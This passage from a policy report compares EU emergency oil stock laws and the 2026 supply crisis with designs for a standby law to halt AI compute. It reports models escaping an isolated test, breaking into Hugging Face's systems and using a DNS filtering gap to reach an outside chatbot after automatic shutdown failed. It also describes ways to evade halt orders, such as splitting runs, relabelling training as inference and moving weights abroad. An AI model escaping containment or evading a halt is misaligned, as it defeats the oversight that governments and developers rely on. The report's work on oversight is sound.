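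### Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden

These four countries should make a good comparison because they use different stockholding models, but the published figures cover what they promised much better than what they delivered. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the accounts of the release.

| | Germany | Netherlands | Spain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the stocks | Agency | Agency and companies | Agency and companies | Companies |
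| Legal act in 2026 | Ordinance of 17 March | – | – | – |
| Instrument | Lower minimum for the agency, which sells the oil | – | – | – |
| Promised in March | 19.5 million barrels | – | 11.6 million barrels | – |
| Delivered | – | First draws announced by 28 July | – | – |

Germany had its ordinance in place six days after the IEA decision. Ship Universe, a shipping website, reports that Germany contributed 2.64 million tonnes, about an eighth of what EBV held a year earlier. The ordinance lowered EBV's minimum for crude by 400,000 tonnes. If the ordinance covered the entire German contribution, about 85% of the oil was refined products, which were ready for use.

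EBV must be able to deliver its refined products within 90 days and its crude within 150 days. Counting from 18 March, those periods ended in mid-June and mid-August. The ordinance ran until 31 August, which left enough time to deliver the whole German share. However, the ordinance only permitted lower stocks, so it doesn't prove that anyone collected the oil.

The Netherlands was much slower. S&P Global Energy reported on 28 July that the Dutch had announced their first draws only after the IEA had counted the 63 million barrels. More than four months had passed since the IEA decision. The Dutch minister can act as soon as an oil crisis threatens, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

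Spain promised to release about 11.6 million barrels, the third-largest amount in the EU, after Germany and France (14.6 million) and ahead of Italy (10 million). Its agency held 42 days of stocks and companies held 50. If Spain divided the release in the same proportions, the agency supplied about 5.3 million barrels and the companies 6.3 million. Officials could verify the agency's share much more easily than the companies'.

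Sweden would be the most useful comparison because companies hold all its emergency stocks, but Euronews listed only the four largest contributors, which didn't include Sweden. The crisis therefore provides almost no direct evidence of how well a system based entirely on companies works. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the oil laws to private owners of AI computing capacity.

### Whether Europe delivered what it promised

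The EU's release of 92 million barrels was meant to be gradual, so the IEA's count of 63 million does not by itself show that Europe fell short. At an even pace over Kpler's 160 days, starting on 18 March, the EU would have released about 60 million barrels by 1 July and 76 million by 28 July. Europe was therefore on schedule if the IEA's count dates from the start of July, and about 13 million barrels behind if it dates from the end.

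Even this comparison may overstate the EU's performance, because the IEA's "Europe" probably includes IEA members outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Norway, whose oil would count towards the 63 million barrels but not the 92 million.

Stock statistics suggest a smaller release. The EU's emergency stocks in July were 4.2% lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 4.5 million tonnes, or roughly 34 million barrels. This is little more than half of the reported release. Stocks may have grown between July 2025 and the start of the war, or some states may already have begun refilling. Non-EU countries may also account for part of the difference.

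Eurostat found that commercial stocks were up in July. Part of the increase may be emergency oil that became commercial stock when governments lowered company obligations. Companies may also have bought released oil and stored it, or imported more. Only delivery records from individual depots could show which of these happened.

### The law, a choice to wait, or the wrong oil

The delays may have happened because the law was slow, governments chose to keep their oil, or the reserves contained too much crude and too little diesel and jet fuel.

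Germany's ordinance is good evidence against the first explanation, at least for a country with one agency and a clause that refers to IEA decisions. Other national laws may still have caused delays. A Dutch minister who wanted to compel companies to deliver might have faced the old doubt over whether a flexible IEA action activates that power. A country with a company system might also have had to make new calculations for dozens of firms. But these problems would more easily explain a delay of weeks than one of four months.

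The evidence that governments chose to wait is stronger. On a Thursday early in the crisis, the Commission asked governments to report by that evening whether they planned to release oil, according to BTA's *EC Asks EU Countries to Report by Thursday Evening Plans*. The Commission's spokesperson said each country decided for itself how to use its stocks. On 22 April the Commission still saw no immediate threat to supply, although it described stocks of some fuels as tight.

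The European Commission's *Oil Coordination Group confirms no immediate supply concerns in the EU* (2026) records that experts repeated this assessment at a meeting on 23 July, concluding that commercial stocks and alternative suppliers could meet demand. The group also warned that a long conflict could tighten the market within weeks or months. A government could reasonably read this as advice to save its reserve for a worse shortage.

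Waiting hurt everyone else, because oil that stays in Dutch tanks does not lower the world price or replace a cargo elsewhere. It also meant guessing how long the war would last. A government that released everything in March would have had nothing left for the diesel shortage in autumn.

The same hesitation could undermine a power to halt AI work. A minister may have a valid law and a draft order ready and still wait, because the experts conclude at each meeting that the situation is not quite an emergency yet.

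The third explanation fits jet fuel best. The European Commission calculated in *AccelerateEU* (2026), its crisis plan of 22 April, that the EU imported about 40% of its jet fuel and that roughly half of those imports came through the Strait of Hormuz. The closure threatened about a fifth of the EU's jet fuel consumption. The directive's 75% rule lets a state leave jet fuel out of its refined stocks entirely.

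A fairly small reserve of jet fuel would have helped a great deal. A country that normally uses 6,000 tonnes a day and loses a fifth of its supply is short 1,200 tonnes a day. A stock equal to 30 days of normal consumption, or 180,000 tonnes, would fill that gap for 150 days. Crude is a poor substitute because a refinery can turn only part of each barrel into jet fuel.

The explanation is less convincing for diesel. The EU's emergency stocks still contained 36.5 million tonnes of diesel and similar fuels in July. The October pledge of 20.5 million barrels is about 2.75 million tonnes, or 7.5% of that. Europe as a whole had diesel it could have released earlier, though some countries may have had little of their own. The Dutch agency had some, since it had been selling diesel in 2025 to make room for petrol.

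The data can't separate the three causes. Separating them would require each government to publish the date of its legal act and the date, size and product of each delivery. From what is known, a choice to wait probably mattered most for diesel and the composition of the stocks for jet fuel, while slow law is the weakest general explanation of the three, given the German case.

### What the Commission, the Dutch and the storage industry concluded

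The Commission began revising the directive during the crisis. A July consultation note seen by S&P Global Energy said the conflict had exposed "concrete operational failures" in the EU's oil security framework. S&P's article doesn't list the failures, but it quotes two lessons from the note: that the EU must prepare for longer disruptions, and that it depends on imported jet fuel.

The Commission's April plan promised to coordinate the timing and volume of releases by region, to map Europe's refineries, and to set up a Fuel Observatory that would track the production, trade and stocks of transport fuels. The need to create such a body two months into a war suggests that the Commission lacked good information about fuel supplies. Munster and colleagues reported at the end of April that nobody knew how much fuel the continent had.

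Even the basic figures were confusing. On 4 March the Oil Coordination Group concluded that EU reserves exceeded 90 days, but on 9 March the Commission's spokeswoman said that member states held between 85 and 90 days of stocks. Both could be true if one figure described individual states and the other an average, but only if some states held more than 90 days.

The Dutch economics ministry saw no clear reason to raise the minimum above 90 days of net imports. Maurits Kreijkes of Evos, a Dutch storage terminal operator, also thought the Commission was collecting information rather than preparing an increase.

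FETSA, the federation of European tank storage companies, and the fuel suppliers' association UPEI welcomed a European Parliament resolution that called for a review of the directive. FETSA's director, Ravi Bhatiani, told S&P that the existing stocks suited refinery stoppages or a closure of the Suez Canal lasting a few days, but not a long geopolitical conflict. He wanted the stocks to hold more refined products and to include biofuels, and he wanted private operators to have "risk preparedness" duties. FETSA's members rent out tanks and would earn money from larger stocks, but he may still be right about the length of the crisis.

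So far, the evidence favours the Dutch on the size of the reserve. The EU held roughly 108 million tonnes, or 800 million barrels, in July 2025. Even if the EU had supplied all 63 million barrels of the European release, it would have used only about 8% of its stocks. Bhatiani could answer that governments held back because they feared running out, and that a larger reserve would have made them more willing to sell.

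He predicted the politics better, warning that politicians lose their ambition as soon as a crisis seems to be ending and that larger stocks would give governments a "fiscal headache". The additional cost of Europe's fossil fuel imports rose from €24 billion in the first 52 days to about €53 billion by mid-July, according to European Commission (2026). Any likely change to the stocks would cost far less, but a finance minister has to find the money for new stocks in advance, whereas importers and their customers pay the higher fuel bill over many months.

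### The proposal of 2 December 2026

The Commission presented its reform on 2 December, together with a proposal to merge the EU's gas and electricity rules. The main change for oil is to what the stocks contain. Each member state would choose its mix of products based on a national risk assessment, and diesel and jet fuel would make up a larger share, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, enerji arz güvenliğini güçlendirmek için yeni kurallar önerdi* (2026). Renewable and low-carbon fuels could count towards the target.

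This is a sensible response to the jet fuel problem. A country with several refineries can justify keeping more crude than one that imports all its fuel. But the method also lets a government choose to plan for a risk that suits it. In April the Commission was considering stock requirements for individual products, which would have left less room for this. The new rule's value will depend on whether anyone can reject a weak national assessment.

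Holding more refined products and less crude may cost less than it first appears. Suppose crude costs €500 a tonne and diesel €750. Under the present conversion rules, a state that counts only the main fuels can replace 1 million tonnes of crude with 800,000 tonnes of diesel. The diesel would cost €600 million, compared with €500 million for the crude, but would need a fifth less storage by weight. Jet fuel is harder to store because, as S&P Global Energy notes, it needs tanks and pipes of a higher standard.

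Traders told S&P that refilling depleted stocks might support oil demand for at least a year after the conflict. If all states also had to buy more diesel and jet fuel that year, they would be competing for the scarcest products. A long transition would avoid this, but states would keep the old mix of stocks for longer.

The proposal would also create three EU-wide crisis levels: early warning, alert and emergency. The Commission would have a role at each of the upper two.

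| Crisis level | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|
| Early warning | No specific power reported |
| EU-wide alert | Ask refineries to increase production |
| Regional or EU-wide emergency | Take a more active part in coordinating measures such as stock releases |

Common alert levels could reduce the hesitation seen in spring and summer, because declaring an alert would require officials to say that the situation had changed. But the levels could also give officials another decision to postpone. The request to refineries appears in the headline of Europa Press' *Bruselas propone reforzar las reservas de diésel y queroseno* (2026), but its effect is doubtful because a refinery with spare capacity already has good reason to use it when diesel is expensive.

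The reported changes would let the Commission help governments agree on when to release oil and how much, but would not let it make the Netherlands sell in March instead of July. The proposal therefore addresses the wrong mix of oil more directly than a government's choice to wait.

Emergency stocks could also supply the armed forces and the defence industry during a crisis. Euronews' *EU puts military fuel needs at heart of new oil security strategy* (2026) reported in November that the Commission was adding military fuel needs to the planning of national stocks. If the minimum stays at 90 days, any oil set aside for the military reduces what civilians can count on, so national law will have to decide who has priority. For example, a country that stored 300,000 tonnes of jet fuel and reserved 100,000 for its air force would have 200,000 left for airlines.

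Anadolu Ajansı's and Gaveas's accounts of the proposal, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU energy security overhaul amid 'dangerous times'* (2026), do not mention changes to central agencies, company obligations or tickets. This is only weak evidence that the rules would stay the same, because a short news report is unlikely to cover details such as the notice period for delegation. The proposal's legal text would show whether it amends those rules.

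A new product mix would affect all three even if their rules did not change. Agencies would have to buy different fuels and perhaps rent different tanks. Where companies hold the stocks, a legislature would have to decide whether an importer of petrol must help pay for jet fuel. This would resemble the Bulgarian dispute over fuel oil. Tickets on crude would become less useful, and tickets on jet fuel would probably become more expensive.

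Some agencies are already changing their arrangements, and Ireland's didn't need a new EU law to do so. NewsIreland.EU reports that the agency, NORA, which has relied partly on short-term tickets, has leased its own storage in Dublin and Kerry to protect the country's 90-day stock.

The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal. S&P Global Energy notes that member states typically get years to put new stock rules into national law, so the next disruption may well come while the 2009 directive still applies.

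## What a halt order to AI compute owners has to achieve

A halt to AI work could have several aims, unlike an oil release, which is meant to get more fuel to users and whose result can be measured in tonnes. A government has to choose among those aims before it can borrow any clause from the oil laws. Companies use their chips to train models, which means adjusting them on data or practice tasks, and to run finished models, which is called inference. An order that stops one of these uses may not affect the other.

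### Three kinds of halt order

The narrowest halt order is a run order, which stops one named training run, for instance because the model has broken out of its test environment. A threshold order stops every training run above a set size, whoever is behind it. A capacity order cuts the total computing that a company may use. It makes most sense when officials can't tell which of the company's jobs is dangerous, or when the danger comes from models already in use.

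The company that trains a model often doesn't own the machines. The research group Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as its user. In other cases, a cloud provider rents the owner's machines to the developer. A law that covered only compute owners would miss the developer, who knows what each job is and can stop one without disturbing the rest.

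| | Run order | Threshold order | Capacity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The developer | Every developer with a large run | The developer and its cloud providers |
| Who can act if they refuse | The cloud provider, by closing the developer's access | Cloud providers, for their largest customers | The data centre owner, by cutting the power |
| Realistic deadline | Minutes to an hour | One to a few days | A day or more, so that essential users can move |
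| Evidence of compliance | Job records and a saved copy of the model that no longer changes | A list of large runs, checked against cloud bills | Electricity meters and counts of active chips |

The deadlines are rough estimates. A threshold order takes longer than a run order mainly because officials first have to find out which runs it covers.

The size of a run is the number of calculations it uses. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 of them. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10^15 a second at its peak, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for real training. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, the newer SpaceXAI site, would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. If one run used the whole site, it would pass the EU's threshold in:

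10^25 ÷ (1.4 million × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 18,000 seconds, or about five hours

A threshold order therefore has to cover runs by their planned size. If it counted only the calculations done so far, a company could start a run below the limit and exceed it the same day. Companies could also divide one large run into several smaller ones, much as an oil importer might split itself up to escape a stock duty. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is hard to classify because the model generates a lot of output while it practises, and a developer could label that work inference.

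A capacity order avoids these arguments but may not reduce training. Suppose a company uses 1,000 megawatts of computing, 300 for training and 700 for customers. If a government orders a 50% cut, the company can take all 500 megawatts from customers and continue all its training. Only a cut of more than 70% is certain to affect training. The order may also harm customers who have no part in the danger. Epoch AI notes that Google's computing power serves its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, other parts of Google, and outside cloud customers.

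### Where the computing power is

The largest sites are easy to name. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 MW in November, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. These figures cover only computing hardware, not cooling. Each site can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. About 80% of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could plausibly have a capacity of anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, so its lead over Colossus 2 is uncertain.

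Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also noted in its newsletter that OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on these companies for access to chips. A government with authority over all five could reach most of the world's capacity with five orders, while Germany's oil agency has to deal with 94 members.

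The use of AI computing power is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and the other best-funded developers together probably used less than half. An order addressed only to leading developers might therefore leave more than half of the world's capacity running, and some of that capacity would be for rent.

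Officials would also struggle to list every site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity. The rest is at sites that Epoch has not yet added or can't easily find, especially those below 100 MW. New sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Yearly calculation works for oil stocks, but a register of data centres updated once a year would be badly out of date.

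Most of the tracked sites are in the United States, so a halt order from an EU government would reach little of the leading developers' capacity, however it is worded. China's position is harder to judge, but Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

A single training run may soon need more than one site. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run in 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. The Colossus 2 data centre should have about 1.8 million when complete (Epoch AI, 2026). A run order served on one data centre might then stop only part of the run, and the developer could continue it more slowly at the others.

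### What companies can already stop

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its models had escaped from an isolated test in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also adopted a stricter procedure. Staff who received an alert had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune (2026).

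The procedure failed a month later, on 20 September. A model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is about five times as long as the August procedure allowed.

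OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent barriers to the internet. TechSpot reports that the pause also covered running those models with tools, and that the company decided to abandon the escaped model's run and start a new one. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on Friday 25 September. The two dates may refer to different steps. An official who had ordered the halt would have needed to know which date was right, but could hardly have found out from outside the company.

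OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards, including a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this system in more detail. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. The delay exists because the computers keep a temporary record of their permission to run, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The stop works in the shared infrastructure, whether or not researchers have written a stop function into their programs.

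This is good evidence that a developer could obey a run order in minutes, but weaker evidence for the other two orders. Control Room covers inference on OpenAI's research systems, including the output that models generate during reinforcement learning. Early training on stored text doesn't require a model to generate output, so the system as described might not stop it. The description also doesn't cover the models that serve customers, which a capacity order would probably have to include. The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act, but on 20 September most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

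Other companies have promised in writing to stop, but they differ on when they would do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, compares companies' policies, including commitments to halt development under set conditions. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

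A joint pause would spare each company the fear of falling behind. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a pause with staff but might find it hard to get rivals to agree. Competitors who agree to produce less risk breaking competition law. TechSpot reports that calls for a slowdown by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A binding order would give companies a much better defence than a voluntary agreement.

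### How a halt differs from an oil release

| | Oil release | Run order | Threshold order | Capacity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Deliver a quantity once | Keep one job stopped | Keep all large jobs stopped | Stay below a limit |
| Can one unit replace another? | Yes, within a fuel type | No | No | Partly |
| Notice | Days to months | Minutes | Days | Hours to days |
| Addressees | Agencies or dozens of oil firms, at many depots | One developer, perhaps several sites | A few developers and their cloud providers, mostly in the US | One company, perhaps in several countries |
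| Visibility | Inspectors can measure a tank | Only records show the job | Only records show the size | Meters show the power |
| Movement abroad | Slow, by ship or pipeline | Minutes for the model | Minutes, if chips are free | Work can move to rented chips |

The second row shows the biggest obstacle to copying the oil laws. If companies deliver 90,000 tonnes of oil out of 100,000, the country gets 90% of the benefit, and it doesn't matter which company fell short. But if nine out of ten developers stop training a dangerous kind of model and the tenth continues, the danger may be almost as great as before. Tickets would also be useless, because a developer can't meet a run order by paying a competitor to stop instead. It would matter less which company made a given cut under a capacity order meant only to slow AI work in general.

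Movement abroad is a bigger risk for computing than for oil because data is easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might take up 16 terabytes, including everything needed to resume training. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy that in about 21 minutes. The developer would still need enough free chips at the destination. Few foreign sites would be large enough if the US government issued the order, but many would be if a European government did.

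Satellite images can't show whether a company has complied. Epoch AI bases its estimates on these images and on building permits, which show the buildings but not the jobs running inside. An electricity meter may not show compliance either. If a halted run had used 200 of Colossus 2's 946 MW and the operator gave the freed chips to other customers, the site would draw as much electricity as before. Oil inspectors face a milder version of this problem with mixed tanks.

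A company that releases oil gets paid for it, but a halt also costs the owner of AI compute more the longer it lasts. Epoch puts the cost of the completed Colossus 2 at $58 billion. If the owner wrote that off evenly over five years, leaving every machine idle would waste about $32 million a day, or almost $1 billion a month. This estimate is rough because buildings last longer than chips, but it explains why a company might obey a halt for a weekend and still challenge it in court by the third week.

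### What governments can order now

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest powers. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that the provider correct a breach or reduce a systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

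These powers mainly cover what companies sell in Europe. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. OpenAI's compliance framework for this Act and a Californian law similarly covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 are directed at the model's provider, so they leave out a data centre owner who only rents out the machines.

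The fine may be too small to enforce a long halt. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, about what it would lose by leaving a site like Colossus 2 idle for three weeks. If the halt lasted longer than that, the company might prefer to pay the fine.

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, contains no general power to make a company stop, although it looks like a more natural place for emergency orders. Its purpose is to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders in a crisis. Once the Council has declared an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to prioritise orders for goods in short supply, which resembles an oil release.

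In the United States, California has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't let officials halt training. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came much closer. Before training a model covered by the bill, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for any customer using enough compute to train such a model. The bill dealt with the addressee problem better than most later laws, because the cluster operator could still have shut a model down if the developer refused.

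The federal proposals are still bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in a government testing programme. This requirement applies before release, so a company could meet it while training continued. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

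The president's position makes a federal halt power unlikely for now. Condon reports that Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, by contrast, supports "pacing" through joint action by developers and government intervention, though it leaves the detailed proposals for later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that companies should have to document a run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning at the frontier. Such documents could help officials decide when to lift a halt, provided someone other than the developer checked them.

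### A proposal for an international halt

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft international agreement that goes much further than a halt of a few days. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor smaller ones. Members would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities where inspectors could check how the chips were used. They would also prohibit research towards AI systems far more capable than people.

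The limit of 16 chips follows from how long a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 calculations. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years, so inspectors could safely ignore such a cluster. A thousand of these clusters would take less than two days if they could work together efficiently. Training over ordinary internet connections is slower than that, but because small clusters can be combined, the agreement has to track chips as well as buildings.

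The researchers concede that governments don't yet have the political will, and that better methods could make the limits less effective. The second problem may be harder to fix. Suppose developers learned each year to reach the same ability with a third of the computation. After two years, a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes nine times as many today. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit. Its ban on research is meant to slow these gains, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect research.

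Critics can also object that a ban lasting many years would delay useful discoveries, such as those in medicine, and give a few governments intrusive control over a general-purpose technology. These objections are weaker against an emergency halt of a week. The fear that a rival will cheat applies to both the ban and the halt, since a government that stops its own companies may not learn for months whether the other side did the same. If Epoch's estimates are right, a short halt would be less risky for the United States than its president suggests, because a week at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity equals about half a day at the full site. However, China has other data centres, and its companies can rent chips abroad.

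Even after signing an agreement, each government would still need a national law that let it order the companies on its territory to switch off their compute, just as a collective action by the IEA depends on national laws.

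## Drafting a standby law for AI compute from the oil models

A standby law gives a government emergency powers that stay unused until a defined trigger occurs. Few AI rules resemble one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when work may resume.

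Two drafts go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored in July, would let the homeland security secretary order large AI companies to restrict or shut down a model. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and still in committee. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Neither draft refers to oil, so the lessons from oil law are inferences, not published proposals.

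### What an agency could still do

Germany's oil agency can put oil on the market because it owns the oil. An agency that owned 50,000 AI chips could switch them off, but developers would keep using chips the agency didn't own. Buying chips would therefore not help with a run order or a threshold order. It could help during a capacity order, because the agency could lend its chips to hospitals and emergency services whose usual provider had to cut back.

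An agency that held no chips could still keep the register, employ inspectors, run drills and pay compensation. Besides the details in an oil register, a compute register would need to name the company using the chips, a contact who can be reached by phone at night and the person who can cut the power. Two of the Council of the EU's rules for oil would also work well for compute. They require states to keep stock records for at least five years and forbid inspectors to disclose confidential information, such as who owns the oil.

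The inspectorate could be small. If 100 large sites each received four visits a year, and each visit took three people three days, the agency would need 3,600 working days, or about 18 full-time inspectors. Inspectors could start with existing methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) identifies no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or installing controls in them. It gives its lowest readiness grade to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use. A law should therefore rely first on inspectors and on switches in data centres, and allow the agency to add chip-level controls later.

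### A company obligation backed by direct orders

Sweden requires oil companies to hold emergency stocks and release them when ordered. A compute law could similarly require companies to be able to halt their compute at all times and to halt it when ordered. The American bill contains both requirements. Perez similarly proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it, and an emergency power over the infrastructure the agent runs on.

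This is the only oil design that suits all three halt orders, but the law has to cover every company that can stop the work. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. That leaves out a data centre owner who only rents out machines, and probably any model that its developer hasn't released. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although the break-in at Hugging Face in July began in a test. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents escaped, but a minister shouldn't have to argue that during an emergency.

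The UK Parliament amendment applies directly to data centres, but only in an emergency involving an AI system that is already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. Neither draft clearly allows an order to halt a run of an unreleased model, the kind of run OpenAI had to stop in September.

A prior-approval rule, like the one for moving specific stocks of oil from a shared tank, could make run orders easier to enforce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a comparable idea for AI, "multiparty control" of risky training runs. A very large run might need new digital permission every day from both the developer and the agency, so the agency could stop the run by withholding its permission. But a fault at the agency would also stop harmless work.

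### Restricting consumption instead of releasing stocks

Halting AI compute is more like restricting oil consumption than releasing oil stocks. A threshold order resembles a ban on Sunday driving, because everyone in a defined group has to stop. A capacity order resembles rationing and, like rationing, needs a priority list.

Such a list would prevent the company in the earlier 1,000-megawatt example from taking a 50% cut entirely from its customers. The company would have to stop large training runs first, then cut ordinary customers, and essential users last. It would cut all 300 megawatts of training and only 200 megawatts of customer use. Officials would have to check how the company labels its jobs, since it could protect training runs by labeling them as customer work.

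Compute restrictions work less well once a dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses an international ban on large training runs that would still allow the use of existing models. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would also have to monitor small clusters capable of running it, which the paper says might be prohibitively difficult. A national law would have the same weakness, so its drafters should concentrate on stopping training before such a model exists.

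| Oil design | Run order | Threshold order | Capacity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that owns the stock | No use | No use | Can supply essential users |
| Company obligation with direct orders | Works if the cloud provider is also bound | Works if officials can find every large run | Works, and meters help to check it |
| Restriction of consumption | Adds little | Works as a ban on one kind of use | Works with a priority list |
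| Tickets | No use | No use | Work under a cap on the total |

### Paying one owner to stop in another's place

Under a capacity order, a compute owner could buy a kind of ticket by paying another owner to switch off more chips. In a made-up example, five owners have 100,000 chips in use and the government orders a 20% cut. Owner E runs hospital software and wants to keep all its chips working, so it buys a ticket from owner A.

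| Owner | Chips in use | Chips to switch off | After the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| B | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| C | 15,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| D | 12,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| E | 8,000 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If the cut lasts 30 days and a chip earns $2 an hour, A loses about $2.3 million on the extra 1,600 chips. E will pay that if its own chips earn $3 an hour, because stopping 1,600 of them would cost it almost $3.5 million. The total cut stays the same and does less economic damage.

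The trade makes sense only if one chip-hour is as good as another, so tickets can't satisfy a run order or a threshold order.

Oil tickets may add no oil to stocks, and tickets for computing could similarly fail to reduce computing. If A already had 1,600 idle chips, it could sell E a ticket for them without switching anything off. The law should therefore count only chips that were working in a reference period before the crisis, and the agency should record each ticket so that A can't sell the same cut twice.

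Published proposals for trading compute serve purposes other than emergency cuts. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap total production of computing hardware and robots. Companies would bid for permits to build them and could trade the permits freely. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies permit trading to AI to encourage efficiency. Both schemes would run for years, whereas a ticket for an emergency cut, which is an inference from the oil laws, would last days or weeks.

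### What interruptible electricity contracts add

Some large electricity users agree in advance to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, combines such agreements with compulsory cuts. According to the trade news site Utility Dive, data centres and other large, non-critical users on the state's main grid must accept cuts when the operator has to disconnect customers to protect the system. A voluntary programme pays users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand before that point.

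The law firm Foley & Lardner summarises the main terms of the voluntary programme in *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Users receive at least 24 hours' notice and must keep their demand down for the whole emergency. Customers who are already cutting their use can't join, which addresses the idle-chip problem. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the law also requires utilities to prepare procedures and install any equipment needed to cut off large users.

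A government could buy similar options from compute owners. Paying one cent per chip-hour to keep 20,000 chips available for a cut would cost about $1.75 million a year, before any payment for an actual halt. These options would suit the first part of a capacity order, since the owners who can stop most cheaply would volunteer. The compulsory power would cover the rest, including run orders, because a day's notice is far too long for a run order and the developer in most need of stopping may not volunteer.

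Copying the electricity model could also leave a loophole, because users in the Texas programme may switch to backup generators instead of reducing their activity. This helps the grid just as much, but the chips keep running. A halt order that relied on cutting the mains supply would have to forbid the use of generators and batteries for the halted work.

### What a 30-day halt would cost

Suppose a threshold order stops all 100,000 chips in the example for 30 days, and the owners may not use them for anything else. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, full compensation would be:

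100,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = $144 million

Owner A would receive $57.6 million and owner E $11.5 million. If a levy on one million chips in constant use raised the money over five years, the rate would be:

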